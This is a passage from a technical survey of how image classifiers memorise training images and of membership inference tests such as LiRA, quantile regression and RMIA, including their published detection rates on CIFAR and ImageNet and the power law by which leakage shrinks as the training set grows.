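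Feldman considers 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 training images. The subpopulation frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common is 1/i as frequent as the most common. Each training image that the classifier ignores raises its error rate by about 0.47/n, or roughly half an extra mistake per 50,000 new images. About 17% of the training images are the only ones from their subpopulation. A classifier that guesses among ten classes on these images gets nine tenths of them wrong, which raises its error rate by about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points. For comparison, the best possible error rate is about 15%.

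The result assumes that the frequencies have a long tail, because not memorising adds negligible error if few subpopulations have frequencies near 1/n. It also assumes that the classifier cannot work out a rare subpopulation's label from the other images. For real photographs, which never repeat exactly, fitting one image must also improve predictions on others from its subpopulation. Feldman calls this coupling and shows that it holds for some simpler methods, but for deep networks he argues only that it is likely. If some labels are wrong, the given label must still be the most probable one. The result does not apply to a mislabelled image from a common subpopulation, because the network can infer the right label from the other images and may do worse by memorising the wrong one. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it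 is unclear how far such theorems apply to more typical datasets.

The single-image pairs in ImageNet and CIFAR-100 are direct evidence for coupling in deep networks, at least for some images. The rest of the evidence is mixed. Differentially private training, which strictly limits how much any one example can change the result, lowers accuracy. Feldman cites drops from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers and from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits. But private training also adds random noise, which may explain some of the loss.

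Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks do not need memorisation, because dropout could reduce the learning of random labels without harming accuracy on real data. Feldman and Zhang answer that the regularised networks in that study still memorised a significant fraction of the random labels and fitted the real training data almost perfectly. If so, the experiment did not test how accuracy changes when a network stops memorising. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) supports Feldman's view and argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of features.

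### Useful images and wrong labels

The score does not distinguish a rare but correctly labelled photograph from a mislabelled one, because a network needs to have seen either of them to reproduce its label. Some later work also groups the two, such as the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), which counts both atypical and noisy examples as long-tailed. Usynin and colleagues separate them by asking whether a memorised image also helps the network with at least one test image. By that standard, only the ImageNet images in strong pairs have been shown to be useful, and they are a tiny part of the 410,000. Other training images may still help with pictures outside the 50,000 validation images.

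Researchers can avoid the confusion by making the rare and mislabelled images themselves. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) does this with versions of CIFAR that are 60% typical, 20% atypical and 20% mislabelled, so each image's group is known in advance. ImageNet has no such record, so nobody can tell from the scores alone how much of the 32% consists of labelling mistakes.

High memorisation scores are also easy to produce on purpose. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) describes a seller who wants a buyer to overpay for training images priced by those scores. The seller treats each image as a grid of numbers, replaces it with the grid's pseudoinverse (the closest thing it has to an inverse), rescales the result to normal pixel values and keeps the label. This badly distorts the picture. When ten altered images were in the training set of a VGG-11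 network, they scored on average 0.62 higher than unaltered images on MNIST, 0.58 higher on house numbers and 0.43 higher on CIFAR-10. The unaltered images averaged 0.01, 0.08 and 0.23 respectively.

The effect weakened as the number of altered images grew, and with 1,000 of them the increase on CIFAR-10 was only 0.09. The altered images probably have something in common, so each one matters less to a network trained on many of them. The networks' accuracy on unseen images did not fall significantly. Do and colleagues also prove that if a training method is accurate on the population, there are always new examples that it will memorise strongly. They estimate the score from only 100 networks per run, so their individual values are rougher than Feldman and Zhang's.

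The experiment undermines the use of the score as a measure of value, because the highest scores went to pictures that nobody would want. The networks did depend on the distorted pictures to label them, and the score correctly measured that dependence. The experiment doesn't cast doubt on the ImageNet scores, since no seller tampered with that dataset.

### Larger networks and other designs

A larger network has more room to store individual images, but it also generalises better, and these have opposite effects on the memorisation score. Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, measured the net effect with Feldman and Zhang's estimator, training 400 networks of each size on random 70% subsets of the data. Across seven ResNet sizes on CIFAR-100, from 8 to 110 layers, the average score rose up to 20 layers and then fell slightly.

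This is because the average score equals the generalisation gap. Up to 20 layers, extra depth mostly helped the networks fit their training images. Deeper networks already fitted nearly all of those images, so further gains could come only on unseen ones, which lowers the score. On ImageNet, Lukasik and colleagues trained five sizes of MobileNet, a family of compact networks. None came close to fitting every training image, and the average score rose with each increase in size. By the same reasoning, an ImageNet network large enough to fit its whole training set would be past the peak, and any further gain on unseen images would lower its average score.

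The average falls because most scores move towards 0 or 1 as networks get larger. Lukasik and colleagues tracked each CIFAR-100 image's score across all the network sizes. When they ignored changes smaller than 0.05, 24% of the scores stayed constant, 17.5% rose, 14.5% fell, 32% rose and then fell, and the rest followed no clear pattern. With a threshold of 0.10, 40% stayed constant, 30% rose, 10.5% fell, and 19% rose and then fell.

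Larger networks seem to memorise many images less and a sizeable minority more. Lukasik and colleagues say they memorise most images less, but their counts don't quite support this. Even counting images whose memorisation rose and then fell, the total that fell is 46% with the lower limit and 29% with the higher one.

Many of the images whose memorisation scores rise with network size show several objects or carry a label that a person would not choose. The images whose scores fall, or rise and then fall, are mostly difficult pictures with correct labels. Comparing networks of different sizes therefore roughly separates these two kinds of image, which a single score does not distinguish. Because the scores change with network size, an image counts as memorised only relative to a particular network.

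Distillation gives further evidence that some memorisation is unnecessary. It trains a small network to imitate a large network's output instead of learning the labels. Lukasik and colleagues trained one 32-layer ResNet to imitate a 110-layer one and another on the labels. The imitating network memorised less and was more accurate on unseen images. The rising group makes up only 17.5% of the dataset but 97% of the images whose memorisation scores fell. This is probably the exception Feldman allowed for, in which memorising a wrong label does harm because the other images already indicate the right one.

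The design of the network seems to matter less than its accuracy. Feldman and Zhang compared ResNet-50 with a smaller ResNet and two other convolutional designs on CIFAR-100. The networks memorised much the same images, and their scores differed most between networks whose accuracies differed most. All four designs detect patterns in small neighbourhoods of pixels. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and can relate distant patches from the first layer.

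Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, computed scores for two small transformers, ViT-Small and Swin-Tiny. On CIFAR-100, the score distributions closely resembled that of ResNet-50, with most images scoring low and a small group scoring high. On CIFAR-10, the transformers memorised somewhat less than a ResNet-18, with average scores of 0.09 for ViT-Small and 0.17 for Swin-Tiny.

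Zhao and colleagues started both transformers from weights already trained on ImageNet. Such a network can recognise many animals and vehicles before it sees any CIFAR images, so it can rely less on memorising any particular one. The lower scores on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from this head start rather than the design. Consistent with this, the transformers did well when Zhao and colleagues removed 3,000 images, both easy and hard, from the CIFAR-10 training set and retrained. They still labelled 86% to 94% of the removed images correctly, depending on the design and the method of choosing the images, compared with 50% to 63% for the ResNet-18. The advantage mostly disappeared on CIFAR-100. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much transformers trained on ImageNet itself memorise single images.

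### Cheaper substitutes for the score

Training thousands of networks is too expensive for most purposes, and recent work at ImageNet scale relies largely on substitutes that need far fewer. Most of them exploit one fact. A large network gets nearly every training image right, so the first probability in the score is close to 1 and the score is close to

1 − P(correct without the image)

Estimating it then amounts to estimating how hard the image would be for a network not trained on it, and there are many signs of difficulty.

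One sign of memorization is high curvature of the loss around an image, meaning that the loss bends sharply when the pixels change slightly. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (2023) averages this curvature over training and finds that it closely matches Feldman and Zhang's memorization scores. The images with the highest curvature were atypical, mislabelled or in conflict with another image. Some were photographs that appear twice in ImageNet under different labels. No network can learn both labels from the picture alone. Sorting images by curvature helps reveal such mistakes.

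*Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) proves a bound on the curvature in terms of the memorisation score and tests it on 100 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The test divides the images into 50 groups by score and compares each group's average score with its highest curvature. The relation is nearly linear. But the highest curvature in a group of thousands of images is a poor guide to the curvature of the others, so the result is better evidence for the theorem than for estimating a single image's score from its curvature.

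Other substitutes need almost no extra computation, because they use numbers that training already produces. *Towards Memorization Estimation* (Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues, 2025) adds up an image's loss over all of training, and reports that this is 10,000 times faster than methods based on retraining. The reasoning is that a network learns typical images early and memorised ones late, so the loss on a memorised image stays high for longer. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* applies the same idea to the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.

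*APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026) proposes a method that needs only the finished network. It adds random noise to the network's internal signals and records how much noise it takes before the network gives its original answer no more than half the time. For ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, images with high memorisation scores reached that point under much weaker noise than typical images.

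Zhao and colleagues compared several of these substitutes with the true scores on CIFAR. The best was the network's confidence in the correct label, averaged over training. Its rank correlation with the true score was between −0.79 and −0.91, where −1 would mean that the two rankings are exactly reversed. The correlation was about as strong for transformers as for ResNets. But Lukasik and colleagues found that a substitute can rank images well and still miss the effect of network size. On CIFAR-100, the true scores cluster near 0 and 1, more so in larger networks, while the distribution of average confidence has a single peak. Do and colleagues found that distorted pictures that raised the true score also raised the values of several substitutes.

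Substitutes for memorisation scores that are based on difficulty cannot show by themselves whether an image was in the training set, because a photograph can be difficult whether or not the network trained on it. For example, *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) describes a measure of how well the training set covers the region around an image. The measure correlates negatively with memorisation scores on CIFAR-100, but it also works for images that the network never trained on.

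Becker and colleagues also question the score itself. They compared it with their own measure, the accuracy with which an extra layer could recall a random label for each CIFAR-100 image, and found no correlation. The scores cluster at the two ends of their range, while recall of random labels follows a bell curve. They argue that the score directly measures generalisation, because it depends on what a network can infer from the other images, while their measure shows whether the network holds details of an image, whether or not those details help. The two measures are compatible, because the network's inner layers can still hold enough detail about an image with a score of zero for an extra layer to recognise it.

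## Testing whether one image was in the training set

The memorisation score describes how a training method treats an image on average, across thousands of networks, some trained on the image and some not. Someone who suspects that a company used a particular photograph usually has only one network to query. A membership test judges whether that network responds to the photograph more like networks trained on it or more like networks not trained on it. The tests differ mainly in how they estimate the two kinds of response and in how many extra networks the tester has to train.

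### Why one threshold for all images fails

Carlini and colleagues showed that a fixed loss threshold did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 at any false-positive rate below 20%, and that it found no members of the training set at a rate of 0.1%.

Images differ in their loss, both when a network trains on them and when it does not. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared each image's loss in the networks that trained on it with its loss in those that did not. Some images have a low loss even when left out, because a network can learn their label from similar pictures, while others have a high loss. An image's loss when left out does not determine how well a network fits it after training on it, since an unusual image can be easy to fit and a typical one can keep a fairly high loss.

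A loss of 0.01 may be common for a clear photograph of a horse that the network never trained on, but very rare for an oddly cropped photograph of a frog unless the network trained on it. A test with a fixed loss threshold would give the same result for both images.

Improving the measurement hardly helps if the threshold stays fixed. When Carlini and colleagues replaced the loss with the logit and also queried the network on altered copies of each image, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rose only from 0.0% to 0.1%. Using a separate threshold for each class made no difference at low false-positive rates.

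Using a separate threshold for each image did help. In 2019, Sablayrolles and colleagues proposed setting the threshold about halfway between the image's average loss in networks trained on it and its average loss in networks not trained on it. In Carlini and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, this test was right 56.3% of the time, against 59.4% for the fixed threshold, but it detected 1.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

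### The likelihood ratio test

The halfway threshold ignores how much an image's loss varies from one network to the next. Carlini and colleagues' own test, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), accounts for this variation. It is based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. Among all tests with the same false-positive rate, the one that detects the most members compares the probability of the evidence if the image was a member with its probability if the image was not. The full evidence would be all of the network's weights, but nobody can calculate the probability of a particular set of millions of weights. LiRA therefore reduces the evidence to one number, the logit of the true label.

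1. The tester trains many shadow models on random halves of a dataset, arranged so that each image is in the training set of exactly half of them. With 256 shadow models, 128 have trained on any given image and 128 have not.
2. The tester collects the logits that the shadow models give to the candidate image, in two groups: models with the image and models without it.
3. The tester fits a bell curve to each group, which takes only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
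4. The tester queries the target network and notes its logit z for the image.
5. The tester divides the height of the first curve at z by the height of the second, and calls the image a member if the ratio is above a threshold.

Written out, the ratio is

Λ = [exp(−(z − μ_in)² / 2σ_in²) / σ_in] / [exp(−(z − μ_out)² / 2σ_out²) / σ_out]

where "in" marks the shadow models that trained on the image and "out" marks those that did not. The same shadow models serve for every image in the dataset, so the cost does not grow with the number of candidates as long as the tester has all of them at the start.

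The tester fits bell curves to reach very low false-positive rates. With 128 models that never trained on the image, the tester cannot show by counting alone that a logit is rarer than about 1 in 128. A fitted curve can extrapolate further, but this assumes that the bell shape still holds where there are no observations. LiRA uses the logit instead of the loss because the method needs a bell-shaped distribution.

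Carlini and colleagues measured what each part contributes on CIFAR-10, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Separate thresholds for each image gave the true-positive rate of 1.7% already mentioned. Switching to the logit raised it to 1.9%, and fitting the bell curves raised it to 5.6%. They then also queried the target on altered copies of the image, since the network probably trained on such copies. Adding the mirror image raised the rate to 7.5%, and using 18 versions, made by flips and small shifts, raised it to 8.4%. Using 162 versions gave no further gain.

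To test another image later, the tester has to train new shadow models that include it. An offline variant avoids this by using only shadow models that exclude the image, which the tester can train in advance. The tester fits one bell curve to their logits and estimates how often a network that never trained on the image would give a logit as high as the target's. On CIFAR-10, this variant detected 7.1% of the training images.

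Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, ran the published code on CIFAR-10 and found the offline variant much weaker than originally reported. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the offline variant detected 1.37% of the members and the full test 3.39%.

### A hard image and an easy one

The two images in this table are invented to show the calculation.

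| | Hard image | Easy image |
|---|---|---|
| Logits from shadow models with the image | mean 4, standard deviation 1 | mean 6.3, standard deviation 1 |
| Logits from shadow models without it | mean 1, standard deviation 1.5 | mean 6.0, standard deviation 1 |
| Target network's logit | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Target network's confidence | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Target network's loss | 0.015 | 0.0017 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 14 | about 1.1 |
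| Share of networks without the image that reach this logit | 1.6% | 34% |

For the hard image, the target's logit is close to the average for the networks that trained on it, where the curve's height is 0.391. It is 2.1 standard deviations above the average for the networks that did not, where the height is 0.027. The ratio of the two heights is about 14. For the easy image, the heights are 0.397 and 0.368, so the ratio is about 1.1.

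The fixed loss threshold ranks these images in the wrong order. The easy image has about a ninth of the hard image's loss, so any threshold that flags the hard image also flags the easy one, even though there is almost no evidence that the easy image was in the training set.

A ratio of 14 does not prove that the image was in the training set. If the image had a 50% chance of being a member before the test, the ratio raises that probability to about 93%. If only 1 candidate in 100 is a member, the ratio raises it to about 13%.

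In the same example, with a strict false-positive rate, the test usually misses even an image on which training has a large effect. Suppose the tester uses the offline variant and wants to flag only 1 in 1,000 networks that trained without the image. The logit then has to be at least 3.09 standard deviations above the mean for those networks. For the hard image, this threshold is about 5.6, and only about 5% of the networks that trained on the image reach it. For the easy image, the threshold is about 9.1, and about 0.3% of the networks that trained on it reach it.

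### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA with 256 shadow models detected 8.4% of the training images for CIFAR-10 networks and 27.6% for CIFAR-100 networks. At 0.001%, it detected 2.2% and 11.2%. The results at 0.001% are less certain because each network was tested on only about 25,000 images outside its training set, so that rate corresponds to an average of 0.25 false positives per network.

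For the ImageNet experiment, Carlini and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on half of the training images and 64 shadow models. They ran it once, compared with ten times for the CIFAR attacks, and plotted the result as a curve without giving a number in the text. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer list its detection rate as 0.85% at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. With roughly half a million members and as many non-members, that is about 4,000 correct identifications and five false ones. The detection rate at low false-positive rates was lower than on CIFAR-10, although the ImageNet network had a much larger generalisation gap.

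The ImageNet network was itself overfitted, with a gap of 35 points between its accuracy on training images and on unseen ones. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) tested two publicly available pretrained ImageNet classifiers with a much smaller gap, InceptionV3 and Xception. These networks labelled about 88% of their training images correctly and 80% to 81% of unseen ones. Rezaei and Liu trained programs to tell members from non-members by the networks' confidences, revealing the membership of up to 80% of the images and testing the programs on the rest. The programs were right 50.03% of the time on InceptionV3 and 51.18% on Xception.

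For images that InceptionV3 labelled correctly, its average confidence was 84.0% on members and 81.9% on non-members, with a standard deviation of about 16 points in both groups. A difference that small is hard to use without knowing what confidence is normal for each image. But the experiment doesn't show that the traces were absent. The trained programs did worse than the correctness test, which was right 54.12% and 53.37% of the time, so they did not even use the known gap in accuracy. The programs also had no estimate of each image's difficulty. Rezaei and Liu reported average accuracy, which can hide a few images that a test identifies reliably, and they used only 100 of the 1,000 classes to save computing time.

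LiRA can also test a model that someone else trained. Carlini and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 networks that another developer had trained on all 50,000 training images. Against a ResNet-34, it detected 5% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 4% when the shadow models were ResNet-18s or ResNet-50s. The test worked equally well when the shadow models and the target were trained on non-overlapping images from the same source, but it detected fewer members when the sources differed.

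Guessing the target's data augmentation correctly mattered more than guessing its design or training algorithm. Rahmani and colleagues found that using the target's augmentations for the shadow models detected up to five times as many members when a CIFAR network was trained with one fixed set, but weakened the test when a network was trained with all their augmentation techniques at once. They suggest that so much randomness makes it hard to reproduce what the target was trained on and to tell how difficult each image is. Heavy augmentation had already reduced detection to 0.18% in that study, so the weakening affected very few images.

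### Quantile regression

Training 64 shadow models for an ImageNet classifier takes 64 times as much computation as training the classifier under test. *Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the shadow models with one auxiliary model, which does not need to resemble the target in design or training method.

The tester first collects labelled images that the target did not train on and records the target's score for each. The score is the network's raw output for the true label minus its highest raw output for any other label, which is close to the logit when the network is confident. The tester then trains the auxiliary model to predict a high quantile of the score from an image, such as the level that similar non-members would exceed only 1% of the time. If the target's score for a candidate is above the predicted level,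 the tester calls the candidate a member.

Ordinary regression predicts an average, because squared error is smallest there. To predict a quantile, Bertran and colleagues use the pinball loss. For a false-positive rate α, a predicted level q and an actual score s, it is

α · (q − s) if q is above s, and (1 − α) · (s − q) if q is below s

With α = 1%, the pinball loss penalises predicting too low 99 times as much per unit as predicting too high. Raising q slightly increases the loss for every score below it and reduces the loss for every score above it, and the two effects balance when exactly 1% of the scores are above q. Bertran and colleagues prove that a model that minimises the expected pinball loss has a false-positive rate of exactly α, as long as adding a constant to its predictions gives another model of the permitted kind. This rate is an average over all non-members, so it can still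 be above α for some kinds of picture and below α for others, unless the model can also shift its predictions separately for each kind.

LiRA estimates an image's difficulty by measuring how networks trained without the image respond to it. Quantile regression instead uses an auxiliary model that infers the normal response from similar-looking images, so it can miss a peculiarity that no other image shares.

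On ImageNet, Bertran and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that was trained on half the data and had 67.5% accuracy on unseen images. With equal numbers of training and unseen images, their test had a precision of 97.45% at a false-positive rate of 1%, which implies that it detected about 38% of the training images. LiRA with eight shadow models had a precision of 94.57%, which implies about 17%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the precision was 99.64% for their test and 98.73% for LiRA, which implies detection of about 28% and 8%. The auxiliary model for their test took 16 hours on graphics processors, or 128 hours including the search for good training settings.

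Quantile regression did worse than LiRA on the smaller datasets. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its precision was 64% on CIFAR-10 and 85% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94% and 99% for LiRA with eight shadow models. Bertran and colleagues think this may be because the auxiliary model had only about 25,000 images to learn from on these datasets. In most of their experiments, the method whose thresholds had the lower pinball loss was also the better membership test.

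Two later groups got much lower rates from quantile regression on ImageNet. Zarifzadeh and colleagues detected 0.06% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. In *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes*, Thaker, Kale and colleagues (2026) detected 9.0% at a false-positive rate of 1%, about a quarter of the rate implied by Bertran and colleagues' precision. Thaker and colleagues' version may well be weaker, because they reused settings chosen for smaller datasets and their score does not use the true label. The target networks may also have overfitted to different degrees. Until someone runs all the versions against the same network, 28% is better treated as the highest published figure than as a typical one.

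*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition to existing tests that limits the share of false alarms among the images a test flags. The tester sets aside some known non-members as comparison images and computes, for each candidate, the fraction of them that look at least as much like members as the candidate does. Because all the candidates share the same comparison images, their errors are linked, and the method corrects the fractions for this before deciding which images to flag. The guarantee requires the comparison images to come from the same source as the non-member candidates.

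### When the tester lacks whole classes

Both kinds of test assume that the tester has pictures similar to the candidate, but some testers cannot have them. For example, an organisation that checks whether a model was trained on child sexual abuse images may not legally collect such images to train shadow models. Thaker and colleagues studied a version of this problem by withholding entire classes of images from the tester.

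Shadow models fail when they were trained without any images of a class that the target did train on. They give that class's label almost no probability, so the tester concludes that a network trained without the candidate image would have very low confidence in its label. The target trained on the class, so it gives the label some probability even for non-members, and every image of the class looks like a member. On CIFAR-100 with its labels grouped into 20 broad classes, and one class withheld from the shadow models at a time, LiRA with 16 shadow models detected 1.4% of the members of the missing class at a false-positive rate of 1%, barely better than guessing. Zarifzadeh and colleagues' test, which also compares the target with shadow models, often did even worse.

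Quantile regression detected 3.8% of members on average in the same experiment, and for one class it detected 11 times as many as the shadow models did. The auxiliary model only has to predict the target's score from the image, not recognise the missing class, and the features that make a picture easy or hard seem to be partly the same across classes. Thaker and colleagues also changed the score to the difference between the target's two highest raw outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the true label.

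On ImageNet, quantile regression detected more training images than a single threshold did, even when the tester had pictures from only ten of the 1,000 classes. With anywhere from 100 to 900 classes withheld from the tester, quantile regression detected about 3.8% of the training images from the missing classes at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 0.4% at 0.1%. A tester with only ten pictures of every class detected 3.9%, while one with all the available pictures, about 400 per class, detected 9.0%.

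These rates are well above chance but weak as evidence about one image. A true-positive rate of 3.8% at a false-positive rate of 1% multiplies the odds of membership by 3.8. If 1 candidate in 100 is a member, a positive result is right about 4% of the time. The tester would also struggle to set the threshold, because measuring the false-positive rate for a missing class requires non-members of that class. Thaker and colleagues prove that the intended false-positive rate still holds across the full set of classes if the ratio between how common each kind of picture is in the full set and how common it is in the tester's set is a linear function of the auxiliary model's features. By their rough measurements, this condition fits best on ImageNet and worst on CINIC-10 (a larger relative of CIFAR-10), where quantile regression also helped least.

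### Stronger tests with few extra networks

Zarifzadeh and colleagues' test, RMIA, needs between one and four shadow models and compares the candidate with other images as well as with other networks. For each image, the tester divides the target's confidence in the true label by the average confidence of the shadow models. The candidate's membership score is the share of randomly chosen images for which

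[p_target(x) / p_shadow(x)] ÷ [p_target(z) / p_shadow(z)] ≥ γ

where x is the candidate, z is the other image and γ is a constant of at least 1. The second bracket corrects for habits of the target network as a whole. If the target is more confident than the shadow models on nearly everything, for instance because it trained for longer, the quotient rises for all images and a high value for the candidate means little.

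On ImageNet, a test can perform quite differently on average than at strict thresholds. Zarifzadeh and colleagues report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Test | Shadow models | AUC | Members detected at a false-positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single loss threshold | 0 | 64.5% | 0.01% |
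| Quantile regression | 0 | 70.8% | 0.06% |
| RMIA | 1 | 72.2% | 0.06% |
| LiRA | 4 | 71.4% | 0.01% |
| RMIA | 4 | 75.0% | 0.45% |

All five have an AUC well above 50%, but LiRA with four shadow models detected no more members at the strict threshold than guessing would. Four networks are too few to estimate two bell curves for each image, and Carlini and colleagues had found that LiRA weakens quickly with fewer than 64. Even RMIA with four shadow models missed more than 99.5% of the members. Its positive results are fairly reliable, since each multiplies the odds of membership by 45, but if only 1 in 100 candidates were a member, a positive result would still be right only about 31% of the time.

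Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, reduce the number of networks needed in a different way. Ordinary shadow models vary a great deal among themselves, partly because they are trained without any information about the target. Du and colleagues instead train ten networks to copy the target's outputs on the tester's own images, which shows how the target would respond to images it never trained on. They then train each copy further on a small set of images with the correct labels, 100 per class, to show how such a network responds to images it has trained on. To test a candidate image, the tester compares the target's score on it with the copies' average score on the same image and with the further-trained copies' average score on their own training images of the same class. The candidate counts as a member if the target's score is closer to the second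 average than to the first by a sufficient margin.

In tests by Du and colleagues, with no shadow models trained on the candidates, the new test detected 3.42% of the members of a CIFAR-10 network and 7.32% for CIFAR-100, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Offline LiRA with 256 shadow models detected 0.94% and 2.71%. For CIFAR-10, the new test took 6.7 hours on one graphics processor and LiRA took 142 hours. The advantage was smaller when both tests could train on the candidates. On CIFAR-100, the new test then detected 19.82% and LiRA 18.03%. LiRA's figures here are well below the 8.4% and 27.6% reported by Carlini and colleagues, who used different target networks and training sets, so results from different papers cannot be ranked directly. Du and colleagues did not include ImageNet in their main comparison, and it's unclear whether ten copies would be enough for a network with 1,000 classes.

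A tester who has the network's weights can combine these tests with the method in *LeakBoost* (2026). It alters the candidate image step by step to enlarge the differences between members and non-members in the network's inner layers, then passes the altered image to an existing test. The method improved detection at low false-positive rates on several image datasets, mostly for tests that use the network's gradients.

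### Why a memorised image can still escape detection

About a third of ImageNet's training images have a memorisation score of 0.3 or more, yet tests find fewer than one member in a hundred. These figures are compatible because a strongly memorised image can still be hard to identify as a member from one network. An image's memorisation score is the true-positive rate of the correctness test minus its false-positive rate, measured over many trained networks. For the earlier photograph with a score of 0.55, these rates were 95% and 40%. If one network labels this photograph correctly, the odds of membership rise by a factor of only 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4. A false-positive rate of 40% is far too high for the test to be useful.

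Averaging over many networks also reveals differences too small to detect with one. In the invented example, training on the easy image raises its logit by 0.3 on average, while the logit varies between networks with a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 networks in each group, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.045, so the effect is clear. With one network, the likelihood ratio was 1.1, which is very weak evidence.

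The average score over a whole training set is an even poorer guide, because it equals the generalisation gap in expectation. The average should be about 0.35 for the ImageNet classifier of Carlini and colleagues and about 0.10 for their CIFAR-10 networks, yet LiRA detected a larger share of the CIFAR-10 members at low false-positive rates. Carlini and colleagues also found that one CIFAR-10 network was 100 times easier to attack than another with the same gap. Zarifzadeh and colleagues attribute LiRA's weakness on ImageNet to the high uncertainty of its signal on large models. If an image's logit varies widely between networks, training on the image can shift the average logit a lot and still leave the two bell curves overlapping.

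At a low false-positive rate, a test detects mainly the few images whose curves hardly overlap, most of which are unusual. Carlini and colleagues showed this by adding 1,000 images at a time to the CIFAR-10 training set. They measured the distance between the two curves as the difference in means divided by the sum of the standard deviations. This distance is 1.2 for the invented hard image and 0.15 for the easy one. Ordinary CIFAR-10 images clustered near 0. ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object had somewhat larger distances, and CIFAR-10 pictures with random wrong labels had much larger ones.

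Shadow models can therefore show in advance which images are worth testing. One earlier test in Carlini and colleagues' comparison used this approach, examining only the 10% of images least like the others and making no confident guess about the rest. On CIFAR-10 it was right 53.5% of the time, less often than the fixed loss threshold. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 2.2% of the members, while the threshold detected none.

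## How the trace shrinks with more data and better regularisation

A network that learns a class from many images depends less on each one, so membership should be harder to detect in a larger training set. Most of the detection rates so far come from networks trained on CIFAR or on half of ImageNet, which often performed much better on training images than on unseen ones. Whether those rates apply to a carefully trained network with more data depends on how fast the trace shrinks. A simple formula describes the shrinkage for one common kind of training.

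### The power law

Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, studied networks trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger relative of ImageNet-1k, and then adapted to new tasks with smaller sets of images. In most experiments, they trained only a new final layer, the head, on the new images and kept all other weights fixed. They tested the adapted networks with LiRA, which compares the target's logit for an image with the logits of shadow models trained with and without that image.

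They measured LiRA's advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is zero for guessing. At a fixed false-positive rate, it followed

log(TPR − FPR) ≈ −½ · log S + constant

where S is the number of training images per class. The advantage is therefore proportional to 1/√S. Four times as many images per class halve it, and 100 times as many cut it to a tenth. Suppose a test detects 20% of members at a false-positive rate of 10% when each class has 100 images, an advantage of 10 points. With 10,000 images per class, the law gives an advantage of 1 point, so the test would detect 11% of members and do hardly better than guessing.

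The square root comes from a simplified model of training that Tobaben and colleagues can solve exactly. Each image is a vector x of numbers, like those the fixed part of the network would produce. The vectors of a class follow a bell-shaped distribution around the class's true mean m. Training only averages the S training vectors of each class. An image's score is the inner product of its vector with that average, which is larger when the two point the same way.

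Now replace one of the S training vectors with x. The class average moves by 1/S of the difference between x and the vector it replaced, so the score of x changes on average by

shift = ⟨x, x − m⟩ / S

The score also varies because different training sets contain different images. An average of S independent vectors has 1/S of the variance of a single vector. If s is the standard deviation of the inner product of x with one random image of the class, the standard deviation of the score is s/√S. Dividing the shift by this spread gives the standardised shift

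r = |⟨x, x − m⟩| / (s · √S)

The effect of the image falls as 1/S, but the noise that hides it also falls, as 1/√S, so r falls only as 1/√S. The best possible test then has

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + r)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. When r is small, the advantage is close to r times the height of the curve at Φ⁻¹(FPR), and this gives the power law.

The tenfold figure depends on r being small. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.05, as it would with 100 times more images, the advantage calculated from the exact formula falls 13-fold at a false-positive rate of 10% and 21-fold at 0.1%. This may partly explain why the measured slopes are steeper at strict thresholds.

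### Experiments with adapted networks

The main experiments used a vision transformer, ViT-B, with a new head trained on one of six image datasets. For each setting, Tobaben and colleagues used 256 shadow models and repeated the procedure six times. The table gives median results for Patch Camelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue in two classes, and for CIFAR-10. Each row has 16 times as many images per class as the row above it for the same dataset, so the law predicts that the advantage will fall by a factor of four.

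| Dataset | Images per class | Members detected at a false-positive rate of 10% | Members detected at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch Camelyon | 256 | 26.6% | 3.2% |
| Patch Camelyon | 4,096 | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| Patch Camelyon | 65,536 | 10.5% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 91.0% | 46.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 32.2% | 8.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,048 | 14.8% | 1.3% |

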